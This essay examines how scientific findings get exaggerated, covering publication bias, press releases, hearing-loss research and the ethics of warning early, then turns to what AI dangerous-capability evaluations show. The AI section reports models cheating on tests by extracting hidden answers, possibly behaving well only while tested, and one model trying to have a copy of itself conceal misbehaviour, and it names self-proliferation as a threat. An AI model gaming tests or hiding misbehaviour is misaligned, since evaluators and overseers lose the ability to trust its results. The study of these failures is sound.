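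Selection of this kind makes effects look larger as well as more common. Suppose that a drug really lowers IQ by three points, about the size of the gap in the long-term studies of prenatal cocaine exposure, and that many teams each compare 25 exposed people with 25 unexposed people. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so the difference between two groups of 25 has a standard error of

15 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 4.2 points

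To be statistically significant, the difference has to be about twice its standard error, or 8.5 points. Only about one team in ten would find a deficit that large. If journals published only those results, the average published deficit would be about 10 points, more than three times the real one, even if every team worked honestly and reported its results accurately. With 400 people in each group, about four teams in five would find a significant deficit, and the published average would be about 3.4 points.

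In 1996, researchers reported that 49% of children with ADHD carried a certain version of a dopamine receptor gene, compared with 21% of other children. According to Gonon and colleagues, researchers who later combined many studies found a real but much smaller association, with figures of 23% and 17%.

Newspapers then select again from what journals publish. In another study, Koren compared 19 newspaper reports on a pair of studies, one positive and one negative. Nine reports covered only the positive study, ten covered both, and none covered only the negative one. Reports that covered both had an average of 354 words on the positive study and 192 on the negative one. Because this was a single pair of studies, some other difference between them could explain the uneven coverage, but the pattern matches what happened to the ADHD research.

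Press offices add to the problem by publicising work early. In the American sample, 12% of releases announced research that scientists had presented at a meeting but not yet published. Woloshin and colleagues looked closely at 19 such releases and found only one with a warning that the research was unpublished. They cite evidence that a quarter of meeting abstracts that attract media attention never become full papers.

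Publication bias can lead a literature to exaggerate an effect even when each paper describes its own data correctly, but it does not explain why someone would call an effect permanent after measuring it for a day. That claim goes beyond the data, and researchers have much less evidence about why people make such claims.

### Does exaggeration win coverage?

The most obvious explanation is that universities want attention. All 20 American medical centres told Woloshin and colleagues that media coverage was an important measure of their success, and 12 reported their number of media mentions to administrators. The French drug bulletin Prescrire wrote that the unreliability of press releases was "no doubt due in part" to the funding and prestige that scientists can gain by overstating their work. This is plausible, but Prescrire cited no data on whether researchers who exaggerate receive more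 funding or prestige.

A press release seems to help a study get noticed. *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research* (2025) found that American media covered 70% of archaeology papers with a release on EurekAlert!, a news service for journalists, and 22% of papers without one. Universities presumably write releases for papers they expect to interest people, so the release cannot account for the whole difference.

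Exaggeration does not clearly help a press release get news coverage. In the 2011 British sample, 57% of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, and the gap could be due to chance. Sumner and colleagues found similar gaps for exaggerated advice and for exaggerated claims about humans drawn from non-human research. Universities that exaggerated more did not get noticeably more coverage overall. Bratton and colleagues also found no significant advantage, and concluded that there "appears to be no benefit to exaggerating results".

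That conclusion is too strong. In all six British comparisons, the exaggerated releases did better, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Roughly combined, the comparisons give an advantage of about 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 14. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because some releases count in more than one comparison. In the Netherlands, Schat and colleagues found that exaggerated releases were 1.45 times as likely to make the news (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.04). A 7-point advantage over a base of 50% is a ratio of 1.14, which falls within the Dutch interval, so the two countries' results may not conflict, and a modest benefit is consistent with all of these studies.

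Observational comparisons could also hide a benefit of exaggeration. If press officers exaggerate more when a study is dull, an exaggerated release that gets ordinary coverage has got more than it would have without the exaggeration. Bratton and colleagues describe an experiment that avoids this problem. Trainee journalists chose among press releases that were identical except for the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat. Neither detectably affected their choices, and the reasons they gave most often were the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. Trainees may not choose as editors do, but this is better evidence than a comparison of different releases about different studies.

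Even if exaggeration brings no extra coverage, people may exaggerate because they believe it does. A press officer sees which releases make the news but never finds out how a more careful version would have done. These studies didn't measure what press officers believed, so this is only a reasonable guess.

### Bad news

Another explanation is that frightening claims attract readers. Eagle and Sherry refer to a known negativity bias in the media, citing a 2023 paper by Robertson and colleagues, *Negativity drives online news consumption*. They also report that CTE studies linking head impacts to higher odds of the disease receive nearly twice as many news stories as studies that find no such link. That could equally reflect a taste for bad news or the preference for positive results, since a study that finds harm is both. Eagle and Sherry suggest a third possibility, that most CTE research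 has concerned former professional players of American football, the most popular sport in the United States.

Coverage of ADHD research shows that the more alarming number does not always get more attention. In 1995, a paper in a leading medical journal reported a steep rise in the use of Ritalin, and Gonon and colleagues found no newspaper coverage of it. A year later, a less prominent journal published a lower estimate, which received 23 articles, with headlines such as "Study sees lower increase in Ritalin use". This is only one case, so bad news may still have an advantage in general.

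A preference for bad news also cannot explain the many press releases that exaggerate hope. Woloshin and colleagues criticised one release that announced a lung cancer treatment was "proving effective" on the basis of 70 patients with no comparison group, and another that suggested ultrasound might treat cancer in people because it had shrunk tumours in mice. A preference for striking claims would account for both the hopeful and the frightening examples. It would also account for talk of "permanent" damage, because a permanent effect is more striking than a temporary one.

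### Deterrence and good causes

People may also overstate a danger because they want to protect others from it. The official behind the ecstasy postcards and the ChatGPT essay study's lead author both gave reasons of this kind, but we don't know what either would have said without that motive.

Political campaigns can make use of an overstated finding. Chavkin (2001), in *Cocaine and Pregnancy*, argued that the crack baby had become a poster child for one side in each of two heated American controversies, one of them the war on drugs. This would help explain why the claim lasted so long after researchers had begun to doubt it. But it is an interpretation, and it does not show how much less people would have exaggerated if no one had stood to gain politically.

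Such alarm may do some good. In *Studies of Cocaine-Exposed Human Infants*, Lester, LaGasse and colleagues agreed that the early reports were exaggerated, but said that a valid concern for children had led scientists to make a substantial effort to study the effects of drug exposure before birth. Without that research, nobody would know that the forecasts were wrong. That is a reason to fund follow-up studies when a danger looks plausible, but it does not justify describing the results before the studies exist, particularly since the mistake hurt the families.

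Exaggeration clearly does not require a good cause, since universities often overstate what an experiment on mice means for people. Some distortion may have no motive. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review published in 2026, points to time pressure in newsrooms and to surveys in which many daily newspaper reporters lacked training in health coverage or statistics. A reporter who does not know that a scan at 48 hours cannot show whether an effect is permanent could overstate the finding without meaning to. However, the surveys measured training rather than accuracy, and reporters' lack of training cannot explain errors that scientists approved before a reporter saw them.

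### What changed when universities agreed to mention animals

One cause of overstatement has little to do with publicity, and its effect shows in the data. British researchers and press officers told Bratton and colleagues that they sometimes left animals out of press releases to avoid revealing where animal research took place. A release that doesn't mention the mice reads as if the study had been about people. From May 2014, most of the universities in the sample signed a national agreement on openness, promising to include information about animal research in their press releases. The share of releases that applied non-human results to people fell from 36% in 2011 to 21% in 2014 and 2015, a drop too large to put down to chance.

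Bratton and colleagues think the agreement was probably responsible. The timing fits only partly, because they collected half their sample between January and June 2014, when many universities had not yet signed, although many had already joined an earlier declaration of openness at the end of 2012. The study also had no comparison group of universities that made no such promise, so some other change in those years could have caused the fall.

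Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that overstated causal claims also became less common in press releases after researchers began to publish studies of the problem. Those studies did not necessarily cause the decline.

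## When is it right to warn of lasting harm before long-term data exist?

An experiment on mice gave good reason to think that temporary hearing loss, such as the dulled hearing that clears up the day after a loud concert, might not be harmless. *Toward a Differential Diagnosis of Hidden Hearing Loss in Humans* reports that several US agencies treated such loss as benign when they set limits on workplace noise, because the ear recovers. If the agencies were wrong, scientists who waited for long-term data before warning anyone would have let people damage their ears in the meantime.

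### Mice whose hearing came back

In *Adding Insult to Injury*, Kujawa and Liberman (2009) exposed mice to two hours of noise at 100 decibels (dB). A day later, high-pitched sounds had to be about 40 dB louder than before to produce a detectable response in the auditory nerve. Within two weeks, the required loudness had returned to normal, and it stayed there. The hair cells, which convert vibrations into signals, had survived.

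But many of the connections between hair cells and nerve fibres were lost. In the worst-affected part of the inner ear, the number of synaptic ribbons, which mark these connections, fell from about 16 per inner hair cell to fewer than seven within a day. The number had not recovered eight weeks later, when the nerve's response to loud sounds was still more than 60% below normal. The nerve cells died much more slowly. Their numbers were close to normal at two weeks, but about half had died after two years, compared with less than a tenth in unexposed mice of the same age.

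Standard hearing tests can miss this damage because they measure the quietest sound someone can detect. Losing half the nerve fibres halves the response to a given sound, but a slightly louder sound makes up the difference, since the remaining fibres fire faster and neighbouring ones join in. In these mice, losing more than half the response raised this threshold by less than 5 dB. Kujawa and Liberman expected the loss to matter more when someone tries to follow speech in a noisy room, a problem researchers now call "hidden hearing loss". They did not test whether the mice had trouble hearing in noise.

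Each count of ribbons or nerve cells came from only four to seven exposed ears, but the losses were large. A later study of a possible treatment, *Heat shock pathway activation by TRC051384 protects spiral ganglion neurons*, used the same noise on the same strain of mouse and got a similar result. Two weeks after the noise, thresholds in 16-week-old mice had almost returned to normal, but the nerve's response to high-pitched sounds was still about 50% lower.

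### Is the damage permanent?

Kujawa and Liberman's 2009 conclusion that the damage was "irreversible in the adult" was too general. *Cochlear Synaptic Degeneration and Regeneration After Noise* (Hickman, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021), from Liberman's laboratory, reported that guinea pigs can lose as many ribbons as mice but then regain nearly all of them. *Noise-induced synaptic loss and its post-exposure recovery* (Wu, Liberman and Liberman, 2024) compared the mouse strain from the 2009 experiment with another. After slightly quieter noise, both strains partly recovered, but the second recovered more.

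Much of that recovery was in a receptor protein that researchers stain to find the connections. The protein became scarce for a while, so some connections may only have looked lost. This temporary shortage cannot explain the 2009 result, because Kujawa and Liberman counted ribbons instead, and half the nerve cells in the affected region had died by two years later.

Wang, Aiken and Wang (2025), in *Consequences and Mechanisms of Noise‐Induced Cochlear Synaptopathy and Hidden Hearing Loss*, go much further, calling the loss reversible "in most species". But as they acknowledge, the studies of rats, chinchillas and rhesus monkeys measured the loss at a single time point, so those studies cannot show whether it recovers. The evidence of repair comes from guinea pigs and certain strains of mice, and much of it from Jian Wang's own group. Repaired connections may also work poorly. A month after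 noise exposure, guinea pigs had regained more of their connections than of their nerve response. Both sides of this dispute have drawn conclusions about animals they did not follow over time.

### Does it happen to people?

Nobody can remove and examine the inner ear of a living person. Kujawa and Liberman wrote that the same degeneration "likely occurs in noise-exposed human ears". One of their reasons was that noise makes the nerve endings swell in every mammal examined. But *Noise induced cochlear synaptopathy in rhesus monkeys* (Valero et al., 2017) cites several lines of evidence that people are less vulnerable to noise than small mammals are.

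People also rarely hear steady noise at 100 dB for two hours. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice heard 84 dB for a week. These mice received about twice as much sound energy as the mice in the 2009 experiment, but they lost less than 20% of their connections in the high-frequency region, compared with about 50% in the 2009 mice.

The strongest human evidence for the warning comes from autopsies of people with a history of noise exposure, who had more of this nerve damage than their age alone would explain. But age, genes and drugs that harm the ear can also damage the nerve, and it is hard to reconstruct after death how much noise a person heard. *The Relative and Combined Effects of Noise Exposure and Aging* notes that no autopsy study has isolated the effect of noise.

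Studies of living people conflict. Massachusetts Eye and Ear reported in a press release (*Researchers Find Evidence of 'Hidden Hearing Loss'*, AudiologyOnline) that students who were worse at understanding speech in noise also tended to do worse on an electrical measure of auditory nerve health. This is a correlation, so it does not show that noise damaged anyone's hearing or that the problem lasts. *Effects of noise exposure on young adults with normal audiograms I* (2016) found no significant link between past noise exposure and nerve responses after adjusting for age. It concluded that either nerve damage from noise is not a significant problem in young adults with normal hearing tests or the measurements are too insensitive to detect it.

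In *The search for noise induced cochlear synaptopathy in humans*, Bramhall et al. (2019) set out the evidence for the condition in humans because other researchers had begun to question whether it exists. Vasilkov, Liberman and Maison (2025) still called its consequences for hearing "poorly understood" in *Modeling the impact of cochlear nerve degeneration on speech recognition performance*. *Broadband Noise Acoustic Stapedial Reflex Thresholds* reports that there is still no diagnostic test and that the evidence on whether hidden hearing loss predicts later hearing loss is mixed.

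### The case for warning early

Anyone who had insisted on conclusive human evidence in 2009 would still be waiting 17 years later. If loud music does destroy these connections for good, some listeners would have permanently lost hearing during those years, whereas a mistaken warning would have led people to wear earplugs unnecessarily. People may also take silence to mean that an exposure is safe. So it seems that scientists should warn people as soon as they have a credible sign of lasting harm.

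Early warnings have sometimes worked. Young, Norman and Humphreys (2008), in *Medicine in the Popular Press*, credit the news media with a pivotal role in alerting the public to Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness in children who had taken aspirin. Parents could easily act on that warning because other medicines also reduce fever.

The argument for warning early can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the harm lasts, F the cost of a false alarm, and L the cost of missing a lasting harm that a warning would have prevented. The expected cost of warning is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of silence is pL. Warning is better if pL is greater than (1 − p)F, or

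p > F / (F + L)

If L is 20 and F is 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If F is 5, it rises to 5/25, or 20%. A warning can therefore be right even when the harm probably does not last.

But people ignore many warnings. If a warning prevents only a quarter of the harm, L falls from 20 to 5, and the threshold rises.

| Cost of a false alarm (F) | Threshold if the warning prevents all the harm | Threshold if it prevents a quarter |
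|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 80% |

The relevant probability is that of lasting harm to the people who hear the warning, which is lower than the probability that the mouse result is correct. Suppose someone in 2009 thought it 60% likely that loud concerts destroy these connections in people, 50% likely that any such loss would last, and 50% likely that a lasting loss would noticeably affect hearing. The probability of a lasting, noticeable effect would then be 15%. These figures are invented, but they would justify advising concertgoers to wear earplugs, with F at 1 and most people following the advice, though not a measure with F at 5, such as an expensive change to every noisy workplace.

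### How much does waiting cost?

Long-term data sometimes arrive within months. The marathon researchers found recovery within two months, and the Israeli team that studied semen donors reported it within about five months. Scientists who expect an answer that soon should count in L only the harm that a warning would prevent before the answer arrives. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, reducing L from 20 to 2 raises the threshold for warning from 5% to 33%.

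Permanent harm may also be small. At age 21, people exposed to cocaine before birth still scored lower in reasoning than their unexposed peers, but only by about four points. A month of severe illness can be worse than a slight lifelong loss. Permanence therefore does not justify a large value for L without evidence of how much function people lose.

### False alarms can be expensive

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. Earplugs are cheap and easy to take out, so the case for warning early is usually weaker than their example suggests. In *Health Scares*, MacKrill, Witthöft and colleagues (2023) describe a British local newspaper whose negative coverage of the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, was associated with a fall of almost 14% in vaccination in its area. They also report that publicity about side effects led many people to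 stop taking statins, which reduce the risk of heart attacks.

Such false alarms can also cause irreversible harm. Measles can leave an unvaccinated child deaf or brain-damaged, and someone who skips treatment can die of a heart attack. If skipping a treatment would do as much harm as the warning describes, the threshold for issuing the warning is at least 50%. The warnings about "crack babies" also harmed those children by stigmatising them.

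A warning can also produce symptoms through expectation alone, which psychologists call a nocebo effect. In one experiment described by MacKrill and colleagues, anxious volunteers who had watched a television documentary about the dangers of Wi-Fi were more likely to report symptoms after exposure to a fake Wi-Fi signal, and to decide that they were sensitive to electromagnetic fields. In another, volunteers who had seen television coverage of people blaming wind turbines for their ill health reported more symptoms, and more intense ones, than those who had watched a neutral video.

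These experiments are good evidence that a frightening report can make some people feel ill soon afterwards, but they do not show that the symptoms last. Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Television coverage of a generic antidepressant's side effects increased reports of adverse events by more than 210% compared with print coverage, but some of that increase may have come from patients reporting symptoms they would otherwise have ignored.

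Young and colleagues cite evidence that the Chernobyl nuclear accident caused considerably more stress-related illness than cancer. Chernobyl was a real disaster, so not all of that illness can be blamed on a false alarm. But publicity may make a danger seem worse than it is. When Young and colleagues asked 52 psychology students to rate the seriousness of ten diseases, the five that were often in the news averaged 7.8 out of 10, while five similar but less familiar ones averaged 6.7. The gap was smaller among students who had read basic facts about each disease. Among medical students, though, the same facts made no detectable difference.

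Lost trust could make false alarms even more harmful. If scientists issue 20 warnings, each with a 5% chance of being right, they should expect about 19 false alarms. With F at 1 and L at 20, the false alarms do 19 units of harm and the one correct warning prevents 20. If lost trust adds 0.1 to the harm of each false alarm, their total harm rises to 20.9 and the policy does more harm than good. But nobody knows how much harm lost trust adds. MacKrill and colleagues cite evidence that people with less trust in drug regulators blame a dummy pill for more side effects, but that does not show how much trust a false alarm destroys.

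Their review also cannot show how often early warnings are wrong, because they define a health scare as a threat that later proves unfounded, which excludes every warning that turned out to be correct. In one example, they contrast the World Health Organization's 2004 warning that bird flu could kill millions with the 457 deaths by the time of the review. The low death toll does not show that the warning was a mistake, because a 5% chance of millions of deaths would have justified preparing for them, even though 95% of such warnings would look excessive afterwards.

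### "Might last" and "lasts"

The formula helps someone decide whether to warn, but it does not make the harm any more likely. If the threshold for warning is a 5% chance of lasting harm, a scientist who announces that an exposure causes permanent damage could be wrong 19 times in 20. It would be accurate every time to say that the damage might be permanent and explain why.

Hearing Review (2014) warned that people at loud concerts "may be losing cochlear nerve fibers", and that warning has held up. Kujawa and Liberman's experiment was good enough to justify a warning, but their description of the damage as irreversible in adults has turned out to be wrong, at least as a claim about mammals in general.

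Overstating the danger might persuade more people to take precautions. But it would also make a false alarm more harmful, since people give up more to avoid certain damage than possible damage, and it would prevent them from weighing the risk for themselves. A violinist has more to lose than most people from damaged hearing, but also from playing in earplugs, so her best choice may differ from a concertgoer's.

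A warning can even rely on a lack of evidence. Kosmyna wanted to stop policymakers from introducing ChatGPT in kindergartens, and she could have pointed out that her team had not tested any children. That would be a reason for caution whatever their experiment on adults had found.

### Should the cost of error affect what scientists assert?

Philosophers have argued about this since at least 1953, when Richard Rudner published *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should require more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. If Rudner is right, scientists cannot avoid moral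 judgements by confining themselves to the facts.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can state how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that people use the same finding for many purposes, so how much an error matters depends on the use. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 15% has still accepted the claim that the probability is 15%. That is a fair point, but other people can notice and correct a mistake in a stated probability more easily than an unstated judgement behind the word "permanent".

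In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument by pointing out that scientists make such choices throughout a study, well before they announce a conclusion. Her main example was research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which pathologists disagreed about whether the same slides of rat liver showed cancer. Counting borderline slides as cancer raises the risk of a false alarm but lowers the risk of missing a real danger. Researchers who count connections in the ear face a similar choice when the stain is faint.

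In her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may not take the place of evidence. A scientist who fears missing a real danger can therefore count borderline slides as cancer and explain the rule. But a scientist may not report that teenagers' hearing loss will last just because the warning would get them to wear earplugs.

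Even if the consequences of being wrong are serious enough to justify acting as though the damage were permanent, they do not justify telling people that it is. Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) suggests hedging a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. "Noise destroyed these connections in mice, and it might do the same in people" meets that standard. Hedging removes the need to assert something that is probably false, although choosing which possibilities to mention still involves value judgements.

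### May communicators withhold information to protect people?

Stephen John (2018), in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication*, argues that scientists are not always obliged to be transparent, open, sincere and honest. Many people have an idealised picture of how science works, so when they see the arguments and compromises behind a reliable result, they may wrongly conclude that it is unreliable. Openness can then leave them with fewer true beliefs than before. John's example is the 2009 leak of climate scientists' emails, which gave some readers a reason to doubt well-supported findings.

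Critics object that concealment damages trust when people discover it, and that scientists could correct the idealised picture instead of relying on it. It is also unclear who should decide what the public can handle. These objections are serious, but John may still be right that a scientist need not describe every disagreement behind a well-established result, since everyone who explains science has to leave something out.

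John's argument gives much less support to calling a preliminary finding permanent. It works best when the simplified message is true and the omitted details would mislead people. If a newspaper leaves out that researchers measured an effect after 48 hours, readers are more likely to believe something that nobody has shown. In an earlier paper, *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015), he argued that scientists who address the general public should not let the consequences of error affect what they assert, partly because their listeners have different values.

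## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation of an AI model show, and for how long does it hold?

AI companies also have to decide whether to warn of harm before they have the evidence, because they release new models before anyone knows how people will misuse them. To judge the danger, they and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Each result comes from one version of a model in one test set-up.

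*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. A single success shows that a model can break into a computer network, but testers would have to observe it in a very wide range of situations to show that it won't do so unprompted.

### How testers run an evaluation

Testers start by choosing a threat. Shevlane and colleagues, for example, list self-proliferation, in which a model escapes from its developer's computers, earns money, rents servers and runs copies of itself. Testers can only look for threats they have thought of, so a reassuring result doesn't rule out others.

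Letting a model attempt the dangerous activity itself would be reckless, so testers use proxy tasks that need some of the same skills. METR, a non-profit, wants to know whether AI could automate AI research. It mostly uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a computer can check. A model that does well on these may still be unable to run a research project.

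Next, testers decide which version of the model to test and which tools to give it. A language model only produces text, so they connect it to a program called a scaffold, which runs the model's commands and returns the results. They also decide whether to remove the safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitoring that developers add to prevent harmful use).

The next step is elicitation, the attempt to get the model's best performance. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff test scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and correct failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can use, and check the results for cheating. The process usually takes at least a week or two, and a better scaffold or higher limits could raise the score.

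Finally, testers compare the score with human performance or with a threshold for danger. The right threshold depends on the threat. A 10% success rate is too low for work that must be reliable, such as accounting, but it may be dangerous in an attack that needs to succeed only once. If each attempt is independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are not independent, though. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Trying again would help only with the remaining third.

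### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the testers did not know how to draw it out. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers found that it did much better on some problems when they prompted it to reason step by step. Earlier tests would have underestimated it, even though the model had not changed. Shevlane and colleagues also warn that a model that recognises a test could deliberately behave well until the test ends.

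Testers often treat scores as lower bounds: the model can do at least this well, and perhaps better. But the bound applies only to performance on the test. A high score can exaggerate the danger if the answers were in the model's training data, or if the test leaves out the hardest part of a real attack.

Safeguards make low scores even harder to interpret, because a model that refuses to answer a question about nerve gas scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should test models both with and without safeguards. If a model can't help with an attack even without safeguards, weak safeguards matter little for now. If it can, public safety depends on the safeguards, and the company shouldn't make the model downloadable, because users could train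 it to stop refusing.

Companies rarely reported both results at the time. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the protected model, while Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often it still refused. Meta said it had found no "meaningful uplift" (little extra help for malicious users) from Llama 3.1, but did not make clear which version it had tested. Outside testers mostly had access only to protected models. That had changed in at least one case by 2026, when OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one.

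Testing a model without safeguards gives a fairly stable picture of what that version can do, although better elicitation may reveal more. A finding that the model refuses dangerous requests with its safeguards on holds only until someone finds a way around them, which could happen the next day.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, shows how much a result can depend on choices made after the test. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For most tasks, METR estimates the length by paying skilled people to do the work and averaging the times of those who succeed. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, and a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

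METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes people *t* hours, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6, close to the values for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the chance of success is about 82% on a one-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. The model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 70 minutes long.

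On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made its curves too shallow. METR (2026) reported that this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results gave little evidence of its upper limit.

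The same METR post shows how sensitive the estimate is. Excluding the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few research tasks among them. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed also cuts the horizon, from 12 hours to 9. Better results on easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length. Since the estimate can fall when performance improves, it is a poor basis for precise comparisons between models.

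### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
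|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out removes several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

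METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, not on the time horizon. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What has changed since June

METR had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer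 tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by an outside researcher (ErnestScribbler, 2026), also re-examined the older data, taking account of uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Plausible systematic errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the rate of growth unchanged.

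Doublings can differ in difficulty even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lee puts GPT-4 at about 4 minutes in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024, so much of the growth between them may have been the easy kind. The growth since then is harder to explain this way.

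### From test tasks to real work

METR acknowledges that, unlike much ordinary work, its tasks rarely involve other people and few carry heavy penalties for mistakes. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure therefore shows "almost nothing" about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

Data from inside OpenAI suggest that agents are making real progress, but that METR's time horizons overstate the length of research tasks they can complete. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so the October rate was higher than the March rate on tasks half as long. But a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a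 50% horizon of about three hours at most, far below the 12 hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 in February.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% success. He estimates that AI succeeds at that rate on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tools and ambiguous requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's data, which are not measurements, give figures 33 and 41 times as high. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the extrapolated figures three or four times as high as his.

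The result also depends on the choice of tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a 12-hour horizon in software is weak evidence of how long a model could usefully help someone in a biology laboratory.

### Do a model's abilities fade or last?

A fixed version of an AI model doesn't recover over time as a body may recover from a drug, so repeating the same test two months later should give about the same score. Its measured ability can still change if testers find better prompts, give it new tools or change the safeguards. The closest equivalent of a follow-up study is to test the developer's next model.

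Bowman (2021) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that developers deliberately reproduce a model's successes in the next generation and try to remove its failures. A demonstrated ability should therefore tend to last across a developer's models, while an inability or an unwanted behaviour may soon disappear.

Bowman wrote about language research before ChatGPT, and his main example was a reading test that researchers had altered to confuse AI systems. The best system in the original 2017 study scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on the two altered versions, while a system from 2019 scored 69 and 77. Other researchers were still citing the 2017 failures as a weakness of "current" systems.

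Results from recent models support the argument about inabilities, at least for well-defined tasks. METR listed six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always complete. Opus 4.6, which METR measured about two months later, did better on five of them, and on two of those the success rate rose from 0% to 83% and 100%. Some improvement would be likely by chance, because METR picked tasks on which the older model had done badly, but a jump from 0% to 100% over several attempts is too large to be chance. The list cannot show whether Opus 4.6 had lost any abilities, because it leaves out the tasks Opus 4.5 always completed.

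Models' inability to do tasks that require judgement, such as designing useful evaluations, has lasted longer. These tasks are harder to train for because no program can instantly check whether a research idea is good.

Unwanted behaviour fits Bowman's argument least well. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. A likely reason is that developers who reward a model for passing automatic tests may also reward it for cheating on those tests. METR notes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so the comparison does not isolate the model's own tendencies.

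The problem may remain even if the next model cheats less. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Unlike Bowman's successes, dangerous abilities are ones that developers may not want to keep, but many are hard to separate from abilities that customers pay for. A model that can find security flaws for a company to fix can also find them for a thief. Developers are therefore more likely to restrict such an ability than to remove it, so the next model will probably still have it, and people could use it if the safeguards fail.

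### How soon a reassuring result goes out of date

If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, it is possible to estimate how long a reassuring result will hold for a developer's later models. Suppose that the horizon is now *h*, that it doubles every D months, and that models become dangerous at a horizon of H. The time left is

D × log₂(H/h)

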